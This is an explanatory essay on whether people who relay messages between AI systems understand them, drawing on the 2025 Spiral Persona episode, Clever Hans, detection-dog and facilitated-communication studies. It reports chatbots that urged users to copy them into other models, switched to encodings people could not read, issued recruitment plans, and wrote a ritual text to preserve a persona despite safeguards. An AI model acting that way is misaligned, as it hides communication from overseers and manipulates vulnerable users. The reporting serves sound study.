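# Testing whether a person who passes messages between AI systems understands them

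## What is a human relay between AI systems, and do people already pass on messages they cannot read?

A human relay is a person who passes a message from one AI system to another. The system that writes the message is the sending system, and the one that gets it from the relay is the receiving system. Relaying can be as simple as copying one chatbot's answer into another chatbot.

People commonly pass text from one AI system to another. In United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes that millions of people a day give one system's summary or analysis to another, to refine it or to get a second opinion. He gives no count to support "millions", but most people who use more than one chatbot will recognise the behaviour. He worries that the receiving model builds on the text instead of checking it, so the second opinion is less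 independent than it looks. Each transfer also loses some context and makes the tone more confident. The person making the transfer could catch the problem, provided they understand what they are passing on.

### Copying, summarising and approving

Suppose a waterworks runs two AI systems, one that plans maintenance and one that controls the pumps and valves. The planning system writes a request for the control system to lower the tank's minimum level from 40% to 25% during maintenance. The two systems have no direct link, so a human operator has to pass on the request.

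As a copier, she pastes the text unchanged. As a summariser, she puts it in her own words, perhaps "tank minimum to 25% today", and the control system gets only those words. As an approver, she only clicks yes or no, and the software holds the request until she does.

How much anyone can learn about her understanding depends on whether she copies, summarises or approves the request. If she copies it, the output is the same whether she studied it or never looked at it. Her summary reveals a little more. It omits the old value and changes "during maintenance" to "today", so if the work overruns, the control system may restore the 40% limit at midnight while engineers are still at the tank. If she approves the request, she adds only a yes, which looks the same whether she checked the numbers or was just clearing a queue.

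### What counts as understanding a message

A relay understands a message if they can answer new questions about it and notice what is wrong with it, without help from cues. A new question is one whose answer is not stated in the message. For example, a tester could ask the operator what the control system will do if the tank is at 30%. The request doesn't mention 30%, but an operator who understood it can work out that the control system would refill the tank under the old minimum and leave it alone under the new one. To test whether she notices errors, the tester could alter the request so that it orders the minimum "lowered" from 40% to 52%, and see whether she objects. Some faults are harder to catch. To judge whether 25% is safe for this particular tank, the operator has to know the tank as well as read the request carefully.

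A cue is anything other than the message's content that shows a person or animal which response is expected. For example, the operator's screen might label the request "routine", or she might remember that the last fifty requests were all fine. With cues like these, she can respond correctly every time without understanding the requests.

Under this narrow definition, neither the feeling of having understood nor the ability to recite counts as understanding. An explanation borrowed from the sending system is harder to judge, because the operator may have learned something from it or may only be repeating it. Finding out which requires asking a new question.

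Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, shows why cues deserve this much attention. He seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small movements his questioners made without knowing it. "Clever Hans effect" now means apparent understanding that comes from reading unintended cues.

Facilitated communication is a discredited method in which a helper, the facilitator, supports the hand or arm of a non-speaking person who types. Many families and professionals believed the typed words were the person's own until controlled studies showed that they came from the facilitators. Most facilitators sincerely believed they were only steadying an arm. They were wrong about whose message they were helping to deliver, whereas the horse Clever Hans gave right answers without understanding the questions.

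### The Spiral Persona exchanges of 2025

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". It had taken on a name and a character, and it produced page after page about its self-awareness, recursion and, above all, spirals. Adele Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a long post on the forum LessWrong. Pollak, whose work includes studying delusions associated with AI, still considers hers "the definitive early account" in *Spiralware* (2026).

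Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and a few other websites, following what each user had posted before and after the persona appeared. She used no AI help in finding or recording cases, so that no AI system could tamper with the material. By the time readers asked for numbers, she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and seen many more that she had not written down. She called herself "not very good or organized" at collecting data. She had few full chat transcripts and worked from public posts and comments in nearly every case.

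Those posts changed over time. At first, a user would introduce the persona with a short preamble in their own words and a long statement by the chatbot. Soon the chatbot was clearly writing the larger part of most of the user's comments. By June and July, some users had stopped writing or even signing anything, and almost every comment under their name was AI text. Users also moved their personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models by pasting in a stored description, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Lopez's later article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the models that received them. CivAI is a nonprofit that informs the public about AI.

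Chatbots also held conversations with each other through their users. One user would post a persona's text on Reddit, and another would reply with text copied from a different persona, sometimes for many rounds. Each message was therefore copied by two people. The texts opened with elaborate call-signs and closed with elaborate sign-offs, which Lopez believes were partly there to show the user which part to copy. If so, they were cues in the strict sense, because a person could use them to know what to do with the text without reading it.

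At least one participant joked about this. "We are being used as copy and paste bots", a Reddit user wrote, with a laughing emoji, in a comment that CivAI reproduces. The comment shows that the user knew they were copying, but not whether they also read what they copied. Most of it was readable, since most of the exchanges were declarations in ordinary, if mystical, English.

Some of the messages were unreadable to people. Some consisted entirely of emoji and alchemical symbols. In one exchange, two chatbots switched partway through to a standard computer encoding, and everything after that looked like strings of random characters. The encoded text had errors in it, and the spelling got much worse. Lopez takes this as a sign that the chatbots produced the code themselves and that no one had run the text through a conversion program.

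She decoded the messages. The early ones set ground rules, including the preservation of life, the protection of children and a ban on lethal force. One rule required human-readable records alongside the symbolic ones. A later message, which CivAI quotes, resembled a marketing plan. It called for three short posts a day on X, a daily Reddit comment and two Medium articles a week. It also gave new recruits a first task, which was to paste a certain text into several AI systems and report back. The two users may have forwarded these instructions for people like themselves without reading them.

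In both of her accounts, Lopez writes that the users were "presumably" no longer aware of the contents. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked these two people what the messages said. The public record shows that encoded text went back and forth under their names. It would look the same if they had run each message through a free online decoder, as Lopez evidently could, or asked their own chatbot for a plain version. Lopez drily remarks that when the chatbots set out to communicate in ways people could not read, the "most special user" was the exception. Some users, then, may have had a translation, or at least something their chatbot offered as one.

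### One message in symbols, five models

A relay can understand a message made of emoji only if the message has a meaning. Lopez informally tried to find out whether one symbol-only message did by giving it to five language models (ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2) and comparing their translations. She told the models only that the message was intended for an AI.

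Four of the five models gave overlapping readings. ChatGPT 5, Gemini and Kimi each included a line about not boxing in thoughts or ideas, while Claude Haiku mentioned only breaking free from constraints. All four listed five points in roughly the same order. The extent of their agreement is visible in one line of the list, which consisted of a compass, a helmet and a notepad, then an arrow, then file tabs and a speech bubble. ChatGPT 5 read it as navigation, protection and recording that lead to shared communication. Gemini read it as a principle that dialogue must be guided, safe and clearly recorded. Claude Haiku read it as "navigating and documenting a path". Kimi read it as office advice to know where you are going, shield yourself and take careful minutes before you publish or archive anything. Claude Sonnet 4 denied on every attempt that the message meant anything, a denial Lopez considered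 false.

She concluded that something was being communicated but that "the fidelity is rather poor". She also found nothing mysterious about how it worked, since the emoji stood for the things they depict and a few mathematical signs between them served as rough grammar.

That seems about right, with some reservations. She used only one message, judged the overlap herself, and sometimes asked a model again for a more direct translation. Nobody had independently established what the sending chatbot's text was supposed to convey, so she had nothing to check the translations against. The models were also told to expect a message for an AI, which could lead them to find one. A commenter relayed Kimi K2's version of this objection, that a model asked to decode a chain of emoji will improvise a coherent translation whether or not the chain encodes anything. Another reader tried the experiment with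 real gibberish typed years earlier, and the AI search engine Perplexity could not interpret it. This is limited evidence against the objection, because random typing lacks the conventional meanings that emoji have. A better comparison would have been the same emoji in shuffled order. If the models had interpreted the shuffled version in much the same way, the shared meaning would have come from the individual emoji, and their order would have added little.

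For a human relay, being unable to read a message is a matter of degree. A person can see a compass and a notepad as well as a model can, and could probably guess the same vague gist. But no reader, human or machine, could recover a precise instruction from a message like this. If the planning system at the waterworks had sent its request in this style, the control system might have gathered that something about water and repair was to go down, but it would not have learned the 25% figure.

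The second comes from a copying mistake. Lopez was a careful copier with a professional interest in the text, but partway through she noticed that she had left out a character at the start of the message and the numbers in the list, and she had to redo some of the translations. A missing list number tends to be easier to notice in plain English than in a string of symbols, so a copier who cannot read a message will also find it hard to notice that they have changed it.

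### What the users believed

The strongest challenge to Lopez's account came from a commenter on her post, whom the thread identifies as nostalgebraist. Lopez had described the texts closely but said very little about the people who pasted them into a chatbot or onto Reddit. Nostalgebraist suggested that these people quite possibly believed the texts came from newly emerging minds in distress, and saw themselves as giving something like humanitarian aid. Given that belief, their behaviour needs no special explanation. Leaving out the belief is like describing Christianity as an odd genre of text that infects people and makes them build large buildings, without mentioning that Christians think its claims are true.

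Lopez conceded a good part of this. She had not discussed individual users' beliefs because she did not want to expose them to hostile attention or psychoanalyse strangers. She agreed that most of them took the ideas at least somewhat seriously and acted largely out of altruism and curiosity. She added that they were also motivated by an inflated sense of importance, which she thought the chatbots had planted. Another commenter replied that the chatbots had more likely strengthened one that was already there. Lopez still maintained that users' consent and good intentions have no bearing on whether a persona spreads at their expense, just as a mind-altering fungus would still be a parasite if the ant it infected felt happy and eager to share the feeling.

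However the dispute over parasitism is resolved, the objection counts against the picture of the relay as an empty pipe, because people who believe that a text is the voice of a suffering mind have every reason to study it closely. But believing something about a text doesn't require understanding it. Someone can sincerely believe that a page of symbols is a plea for help and still be unable to say what the third line asks for.

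One commenter gave similar testimony, describing months in an altered state that they came to think closely matched mania. During that time they acted as a relay, carrying chat transcripts between several models, and later condensed the persona into a short text for starting new chats. They said that none of the AI's text means anything definite unless you are the user, and that then "it seems almost cosmically significant". This is one anonymous account, written afterwards by someone who had been unwell, but it describes a relay who found the text intensely meaningful and could not later say what it had meant.

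### Counts and studies since

Every published figure for the number of cases goes back to Lopez. In the autumn of 2025, she guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands. One reader pointed out that most people post nothing online, so the true number could exceed a million unless the personas led their users to post, in which case Lopez's lower range fits better. By August 2026, TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) had reported her estimate for 2025 as roughly 10,000 cases, spread over several platforms including Reddit, Discord and X, and cautioned that the number is uncertain.

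The activity has since declined but not ended. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of the cases, in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it in February 2026. In March 2026 CivAI reported that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting such material since the first withdrawal, and that around 30% of cases had grown into projects such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. TechRepublic, drawing on reporting by The Verge, said that posts fell sharply after the model was retired, while about half of the accounts Lopez had originally recorded remained active.

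All of these figures count users with a persona. It is unknown how many of those users carried messages between two chatbots, or how many carried messages they could not read at sight. Lopez shows one encoded conversation in detail and says symbol-only messages were sent often, but she gives no count.

Researchers have also begun to study private chats, which show more than the posts do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. According to *The Spiral*, a blog post on the study, it includes 391,562 messages from 19 people. One of them asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one in English, and the user pasted it into successive conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot then told the user that the message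 had caused "emergent behavior". Like the Reddit users, this user carried text from one chat to the next, but they also edited it, which is hard to do without reading at least some of it. Evidently, at least some people who paste AI text between chats engage with its wording.

Commenters asked for interviews as soon as Lopez's post appeared. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with the study's first nine participants, all from an online community for people who have been through such episodes. Their answers give some support to both sides of the argument under Lopez's post. One participant recalled that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and that there was a job to be done, the sense of mission nostalgebraist had supposed. Another said that the chatbot had been "planting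 seeds of grandiosity", which is nearly Lopez's own wording. But Yang and colleagues were studying what the experience was like and how people made sense of it later, and they did not show anyone a message and ask what it meant.

Even interviews with Spiral users would have needed some care. One of the readers who wanted them added the condition that the interviewer could be confident of talking to the human. This was a practical concern because these users had spent months posting a chatbot's words under their own names. A relay who forwards the interviewer's questions to the chatbot and pastes back the replies could give a fluent account of any message, whether or not they understood it.

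## How did the Clever Hans tests separate understanding from cues?

According to Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), in the summer of 1904 the horse Hans could apparently add fractions, read German, name the notes in a chord and give the weekday of any date. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had tutored him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Von Osten had turned letters, notes and playing cards into numbers so that Hans could tap those out too. He charged no admission. None of the zoologists and professional horse trainers who came to watch could identify a signal.

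Hans was hard to dismiss as a circus act because he also answered strangers while von Osten was away. One of them, the zoologist and traveller Schillings, arrived as a sceptic in July, got correct answers himself and was soon bringing new guests every day. In September thirteen men investigated, among them a circus manager and Carl Stumpf, the director of Berlin's Psychological Institute. They split up the job of watching von Osten, with one man watching his head, another his right hand and so on, and saw no signals.

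The commission set out only to determine whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose, and it concluded that no one was. It added that it had also excluded unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar, and many people took this to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf later explained that the commission had meant only the ordinary signals of animal training, which the circus manager would have spotted whether or not anyone intended them. The commission had cleared von Osten of cheating, but he could still have been giving other signs without knowing it.

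### With and without knowledge

Stumpf then organised a fuller investigation, which ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, and Pfungst conducted the experiments. His basic comparison was between two kinds of trial. In "procedure with knowledge", the questioner knew the right answer, as usual. In "procedure without knowledge", nobody present knew it. A horse that could read and calculate should do equally well in both, while a horse that depended on the people around him should fail when none of them knew the answer.

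| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody present knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% correct of 42 trials | 8% correct of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The experimenters hid the answer from the people present, using a different method for each task. For the number cards, they held up a card so that only Hans could see it. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could have known the total.

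In the spelling test, Hans tapped the row and then the place of each letter on a chart. Pfungst asked him for three words while knowing the positions of only two letters, *a* and *s*. Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong, so "Rom", the German for Rome, came out as "jjst". Pfungst then looked up the positions for three more words, and Hans tapped all 32 numbers without a mistake.

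Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. If he had run the blind trials in a block, von Osten's supporters could have said that Hans was tired that day or upset by the strange conditions. Other people had occasionally seen Hans fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, but only in single trials, which proved little. In one alternating series, with von Osten asking the questions, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that nobody else could see. On the next trial von Osten knew the number, and Hans tapped 8. He then tapped 8 for a hidden 4, and 4 for the same card when von Osten knew it. The pattern continued with 7, 10 and 3. Tiredness was an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to come and go from one trial to the next.

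Pfungst does not discuss one weakness in these tests. The trial with knowledge often came second and used the same problem, so Hans got another try at a question he had just failed. A second try can hardly explain a rise from 8% to 98%, and the weakness doesn't apply to the spelling test, where Hans got the two known letters right at the first attempt.

Alternation could not rule out von Osten's excuse that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and began to play the fool. The excuse fits the scores in the table. But in making it, von Osten conceded that Hans was reading something in the questioner, without establishing what it was.

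### The blinders

Pfungst first worked out when the cue arrived. Hans answered correctly even if the questioner whispered the question, pronounced it silently, or never spoke it. So for tapped answers, the cue could not be in the question and had to reach Hans while he was tapping. To find out which sense it came through, Pfungst planned to block the senses in turn, starting with sight because it was easier to block reliably than hearing. A tester might similarly remove the cues from a relay's screen one at a time.

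Pfungst settled on blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood at the horse's right side, where Hans could hear but not see him, and asked for a number. He then stepped forward into view and asked for the same number again. Hans had accepted the blinders calmly, but he struggled so hard to see the questioner that in some trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Pfungst counted those trials separately. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, 6% (two) of the 35 in which he did not, and 18% of the 11 undecided trials. He wore the blinders in all of these trials, so discomfort cannot account for the difference.

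Hans scored 89% when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, and the questioner knew the answer in all of these trials. Popular accounts often misreport these figures as the scores for questioners who did and did not know the answer. Those scores are in the table above, such as 98% and 8% for the number cards. The difference matters because the card trials show that Hans needed someone who knew the answer, while the blinder trials show that he needed to see that person. The blinder trials also rule out von Osten's excuse that Hans was mocking ignorant questioners, since Hans usually failed when the questioner knew the answer but was out of sight.

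Sound made little difference to the tapping. When people shouted "Halt" or "Wrong" at Hans while he was counting, he stopped in only 7 of 21 attempts. Pfungst suspected that the successful shouters had also moved. Once Pfungst learned to shout without moving, his own shouts had no effect.

Hans did respond to sounds in another of his acts, fetching a cloth of a named colour from a row. He walked in the direction the questioner was facing, and if he reached for the wrong cloth, a call of "Wrong!" or "Blue!" sent him on to the next one. With von Osten, Hans succeeded without a call in 37% of 103 attempts, and calls raised the total to 54%. Pfungst once turned his back on the row and used three shouts to move Hans three places, from the yellow cloth to the orange one. An experimenter who had studied only the tapping would have wrongly concluded that Hans ignored sounds.

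### A movement of the head

Pfungst found the visual cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans drew back his foot. Other successful questioners made the same movements, but von Osten's were the smallest. Pfungst later estimated his jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre. Hans could follow the signal accurately from up to three and a half metres away.

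The forward lean also explained why Hans tapped faster for large numbers than for small ones. His speed depended on how far the questioner bent forward, and von Osten bent further when he expected a large number. Visitors had taken the faster tapping for intelligence, as though Hans knew that he had many taps to make.

Some people objected to Pfungst that the horse's stopping might have caused the questioner's head to move, rather than the reverse. To test this, two observers started stop-watches together on an agreed tap, usually the third. One stopped his watch when he saw the head jerk, and the other when he saw the hoof go back. The questioner did not tell them the number, so they could not anticipate when the horse would stop. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head moved first in the great majority of trials. The timing evidence was weakest for von Osten, who had taught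 the horse. In one observer's first eight readings, the horse seemed to move first every time, though with practice the observers more often saw the head move first. Pfungst wanted another series, but von Osten declined to take part.

Pfungst removed the doubt by making Hans give any answer Pfungst chose. Hans tapped whenever Pfungst bent forward, even if nobody had asked a question. He even began to tap when Pfungst stooped to write a note. Pfungst told him to tap 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until 14, and got 14. In all, 26 trials of this kind gave similar results. With other small movements, Pfungst could make Hans bend towards the ground when asked where his head was, and look at the sky when asked where his legs were.

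The blind trials had shown only that Hans failed without information from a person. The deliberate signals showed that the movement alone was enough to prompt his response, even when it contradicted the question.

### Signs that nobody knew they were giving

Pfungst had been getting correct answers from Hans before he knew how. When he reflected on what he had been doing mentally, he found that thinking of a number was not enough. For larger numbers, he had to count the taps silently, with mounting tension, until the one he expected. At that tap, his tension broke and his head came up. Hans stopped one tap short if Pfungst concentrated too hard, because the release came early, and tapped too many times if he concentrated too little. Many of the horse's supposed miscounts, jokes and bad moods were therefore lapses of attention in the questioner.

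Pfungst then took the horse's part himself. In the laboratory, 25 people thought of numbers or simple sums while he tapped with his hand and stopped when he believed he had seen a final signal. All but two made the head jerk, and nobody worked out what he was looking for. He recorded four people with an instrument that traced head movements on smoked paper, and their jerks averaged about a millimetre. In a related test, twelve people concentrated on words such as "up", "left" or "no", and Pfungst named the word correctly in 73% of 350 trials. Even people he told about the signals found it very hard to keep their heads and eyes still.

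These results make it easier to believe that von Osten was sincere when he denied giving signs. A sincere denial of this kind is an example of action projection, which means crediting one's own action to someone else. When the first trials with blinders failed, he was astonished and furious with the horse, but the next day he was as convinced of its intelligence as ever. After Stumpf told him the findings, he forbade any more tests, which left a few series unfinished.

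The best evidence that Hans could think came from the rare occasions when he was right and the questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell, a member of the September commission, once asked Hans the date, believing it was the seventh. Hans tapped eight, and it was the eighth. Pfungst found records of seven such cases and thought that nothing had done more for Hans's reputation. He pointed out that Hans often tapped once or twice too many when the questioner concentrated poorly, and that this error occasionally cancelled the questioner's own. He considered this explanation certain or very probable for four of the seven cases and admitted that the records of the other three were too thin to explain. Since Hans also made a great many ordinary errors, a few could be expected to produce the right answer by luck. But someone who remembered only the striking successes would have found them convincing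 evidence that he could think.

### Where the blinding leaked

Before he had the large blinders, Pfungst used small ones, which stuck out from the horse's head because von Osten had cut the straps. Hans could sometimes see round the edge. He was right in 82% of the 44 trials in which he clearly saw the questioner and 24% of the 25 in which he clearly did not. In the other 39 trials, it was unclear whether he saw the questioner, and he was right in 72%. Von Osten counted these unclear trials as blind, which made Hans right in about 34 of 64 trials without seeing the questioner and reversed the conclusion, since he no longer seemed to need visual signs. Schillings also got correct answers from Hans 50% of the time with the small blinders. Days after Stumpf announced the findings, a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on.

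People standing nearby could also have given Hans cues. When the experimenters asked him for the weekdays of 14 dates that they had not worked out themselves, he got four right. The horse's keeper, who was present, said afterwards that he had known those days because the dates were only a week or so away. Hans failed on more distant dates. Guessing would give about two correct answers in 14, so four might have been luck. Pfungst also identified the keeper as the source only after the test.

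In a better demonstration, Pfungst whispered a number to Hans and stepped aside, and von Osten asked for it. Hans got it wrong. Then Pfungst, standing close by, began to concentrate on the number, and Hans tapped it correctly. Most bystanders had no such influence. Once, about twenty people knew the answers and only Pfungst, the questioner, did not, and Hans solved just 2 of 21 problems. The exceptions were people whom Hans was used to answering or who regularly fed him. Since an experimenter can't be sure in advance who these people are, Pfungst made it a rule that nobody present may know the answer.

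Pfungst did not always follow his own definition of a blind trial. In one series on musical chords, he classed trials as "without knowledge" although the experimenter knew the answers and was only trying not to think of them. Hans answered none correctly, so the lapse did no visible harm.

Having the questioner turn away is a weaker safeguard than making sure he doesn't know the answer. Hans could take the stop signal from a questioner whose back was turned, because the man's whole head moved and not just his face. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* describes a recent experiment with explosives dogs that used both safeguards. The handlers turned their backs while the dogs searched, and neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target.

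Even when nobody in the room knows the answer, the test materials can still provide cues. *Working Dogs*, a journal editorial, describes how dogs trained to detect disease in urine samples suddenly got much worse. Their trainers, Guest and colleagues, found that some samples had been dipped with a test stick for a routine urine test and others had not, and that this difference had helped the dogs during their early training.

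### Detection dogs and their handlers' beliefs

A police dog's handler is in much the same position as von Osten, watching an animal closely and expecting a particular response. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested whether a handler's false belief could change the result of a search. They recruited 18 teams, each with a handler and a drug or explosives dog. Each team made eight short searches, two in each of four conditions. The researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

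In one condition, the researchers marked a spot with a piece of paper and told the handler that it showed where the scent was. In another, they hid food or a toy to attract the dog and used no paper. In a third, they put the paper where the food or toy was hidden, and in the fourth they used neither.

The handlers reported 225 alerts. Only 21 of the 144 searches correctly ended without one, according to Erowid's *False Alerts*, which criticises the use of drug dogs. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four conditions, but their locations differed. In searches with a marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than anywhere else, and the paper marker influenced the location more than the decoys did. Searches without alerts were also more common when no marker was present.

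So a handler's belief can affect what the team reports, but the study leaves open how. First Nerve (2011), a blog about smell, notes that the researchers favoured a Clever Hans effect and rejected the possibility that handlers had called alerts the dogs never gave. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, objected that nobody had directly observed what the dogs did. This is a serious gap because the 225 reports look the same whether the dog gave a real alert in response to a handler's cue or the handler mistook an ordinary sniff for an alert.

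DeChant and colleagues also pointed out that working handlers usually don't know whether there is anything to find, and are seldom told where it is. So they ran a different test, with 20 professional teams and 39 from the sport of scent detection. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. About half of the handlers knew there were exactly two targets, and the rest didn't know how many there were.

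In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave false alerts, with no significant difference between handlers who knew the number and those who did not. However, sport teams whose handlers did not know it searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than those whose handlers did, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often.

This is weak evidence against the 2011 result. Handlers in both groups later reported the same expectation of finding something in the third area, so the instructions may not have changed their beliefs. Many teams had also missed an earlier target, which gave even the informed handlers a reason to keep looking. Being unsure is also different from being misled. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were no others, but two of them still called an alert in the empty area.

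DeChant and colleagues wrote that no one had followed up the 2011 study before them. But a dog-sport blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a contrary test that appeared online in 2012. According to the post, false alerts seemed to rise with handlers' beliefs in that test too, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect could still be real if the test was too small to establish it.

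In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues compared searches in which the judge watched the team with searches in which she faced a wall. Accuracy was similar. They called the second arrangement double-blind, but the judge knew where the target was in both. Facing the wall may have been enough protection, since she would have found it hard to signal at the right moment without seeing the dog. Under Pfungst's rule, though, she should not have known where the target was.

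## What did double-blind tests find in facilitated communication?

Hans's questioners cued him from a short distance away. In facilitated communication, the helper holds the arm the person points with, so the helper can cue the person by touch or do the pointing for them.

*A Study of Facilitated Communication in Virginia* (1994), by the Virginia Department of Rehabilitative Services, describes the usual procedure. The facilitator supports the person's arm, may help them point with only the index finger, and helps pull the hand back after each letter. The person is supposed to choose the letters alone. As the person improves, the support should move up to the forearm or shoulder and finally stop. According to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a sympathetic account, facilitators also give emotional support, and some only sit nearby without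 touching the person.

Rosemary Crossley first used the method in Australia, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States in 1989, and it spread to people with autism and other developmental disabilities. Its founders held that many people whom doctors had judged severely disabled could already read and spell, but couldn't show it because they had trouble controlling their movements. Biklen reported on two groups, of 22 and 21 people. In each group, everyone but one four-year-old apparently already knew some words, and most could type sentences. One of his papers took its title from a typed sentence, "I AMN NOT A UTISTIVC ON THJE TYP", meaning "I'm not autistic on the typewriter".

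Biklen offered four signs that the words were the person's own: typing errors peculiar to that person, idiosyncratic phonetic spellings, phrases a facilitator would be unlikely to use, and facts the facilitator could not have known. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, reply that the errors, spellings and unusual phrases could be by-products of the way the typing is done. Facts unknown to the facilitator would be strong evidence only if somebody controlled what the facilitator knew, but Biklen had watched people typing in everyday situations, without that control.

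### Why authorship mattered

Some facilitated messages had legal consequences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* mentions that a court allowed a girl with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability to leave her institution and study at a school after she requested this through facilitation.

Other messages accused people of crimes. *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments on a website run by critics of the method, includes two that followed accusations of sexual abuse. In the first (Calculator and Hatch, 1995), the accused father had to leave home and have no contact with his son for six months. The accuracy of the son's typed answers depended on what his facilitators knew, and was 100% when they had the information. The researchers concluded that he did not have the communication skills to make the accusation. In the second (Siegel, 1995), the authorities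 had taken two children from their homes. The children's typed answers were essentially random, although the facilitators thought they were typing about as well as expected. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

Virginia's officials knew that some accusations of this kind had turned out to be false. They recommended the method anyway and asked for $100,000 for a project to train people in it and study it. They relied on the principle of the "least dangerous assumption", which is to assume, when the data are inconclusive, whatever would do the least harm if wrong. They judged withholding the method much more dangerous than offering it and being disappointed. This comparison leaves out a third possibility, that the method appears to work while the facilitator writes the messages, in which case a family can lose a child over an accusation the child never made.

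### One word, before and after

In 1992, Janyce Boynton was a facilitator for Betsy, a student with severe autism. With Boynton supporting her arm, Betsy appeared to type that her parents had abused her. The authorities removed Betsy and her brother from the home and charged the parents. *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* (Hoffmann, 2018) describes the tests that followed, before the case went to court.

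The testers showed Betsy a picture of a simple object, such as a banana or a shoe, and Boynton a different picture. Betsy never typed the name of her own. Next, a tester took Betsy away from Boynton, gave her a key to hold and talked to her about keys. When she came back, the tester asked her to type what she had seen, and she could not answer. The tester then held up the key in front of both of them and repeated the question. This time, the correct answer came quickly.

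Betsy had the information both times, but the correct answer appeared only the second time, when Boynton had it too. This suggests that Boynton was the source of the answer. A single trial leaves room for doubt, because the second time Betsy could look at the key instead of having to remember it. But the result agreed with the picture trials, in which Betsy had failed every time.

Boynton had been convinced that the method worked. After the tests, she concluded that she had made up the accusations herself without knowing it. The charges against the parents were dropped, and twenty years later she published an article urging other facilitators to have themselves tested by people outside the movement.

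The trial with the key is a message-passing test. One party has information the other lacks, and the tester checks whether it appears in the message. The trials with two pictures are mismatched trials, in which the two parties see different things, so the tester can tell whose information the answer contains. In both, the facilitator doesn't know what the other person saw. In a double-blind version, the people who score the typing don't know the conditions either, so they can't read a hoped-for word into a jumble of letters.

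### The O.D. Heck experiment

Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and colleagues ran one of the first controlled studies in the United States and published it as *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (1993). SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* reprints their summary. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on the critics' website, quotes the paper and adds details of the procedure.

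The researchers worked at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff had started using the method in 1991. They began "with every expectation" of finding at least some evidence that the messages were genuine. They chose the 12 residents who were best at facilitated typing, nine of whom reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine facilitators, five professionals and four direct-care workers, firmly believed in the method.

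The researchers asked the 12 residents for consent through facilitated typing, and all agreed. Their facilitators had told them that the main purpose was to show others that facilitated communication was real. Because the facilitators might have been doing the typing, and so consenting on the residents' behalf, the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or the centre's consent committee.

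The task was to name or describe pictures of familiar objects. A T-shaped screen let the researchers show one picture to the resident and a different one to the facilitator. Some later accounts mention questions played over headphones, but the paper's abstract describes pictures.

In one condition, only the resident saw the picture, and the facilitator supported the typing as usual. In another, only the resident saw it, and the facilitator could offer spoken encouragement but no physical support. In a third, both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and the facilitator supported the typing.

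Staff members unfamiliar with the method judged the answers and found no clear correct response to the resident's picture in 180 trials. That total evidently excludes the trials in which the resident and facilitator saw the same picture, because Saloviita and colleagues report that the pairs typed correct names in those. When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for the picture the facilitator had seen.

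The mismatched trials, in which the resident and the facilitator see different things, are more informative than the rest. When the facilitator sees nothing and the typing is wrong, the information didn't get through, but the trial doesn't show why. The resident may have been nervous, misunderstood the task or been unable to find the word. When both see a cup and the pair types "cup", either of them could have supplied the word. But if the resident sees a cup, the facilitator sees a shoe, and the pair types "shoe", then the keyboard was working, the pair could spell a word, and the word came from the facilitator. Nervousness might lead a resident to type nothing, or nonsense, but it wouldn't explain how they named something only the facilitator could see.

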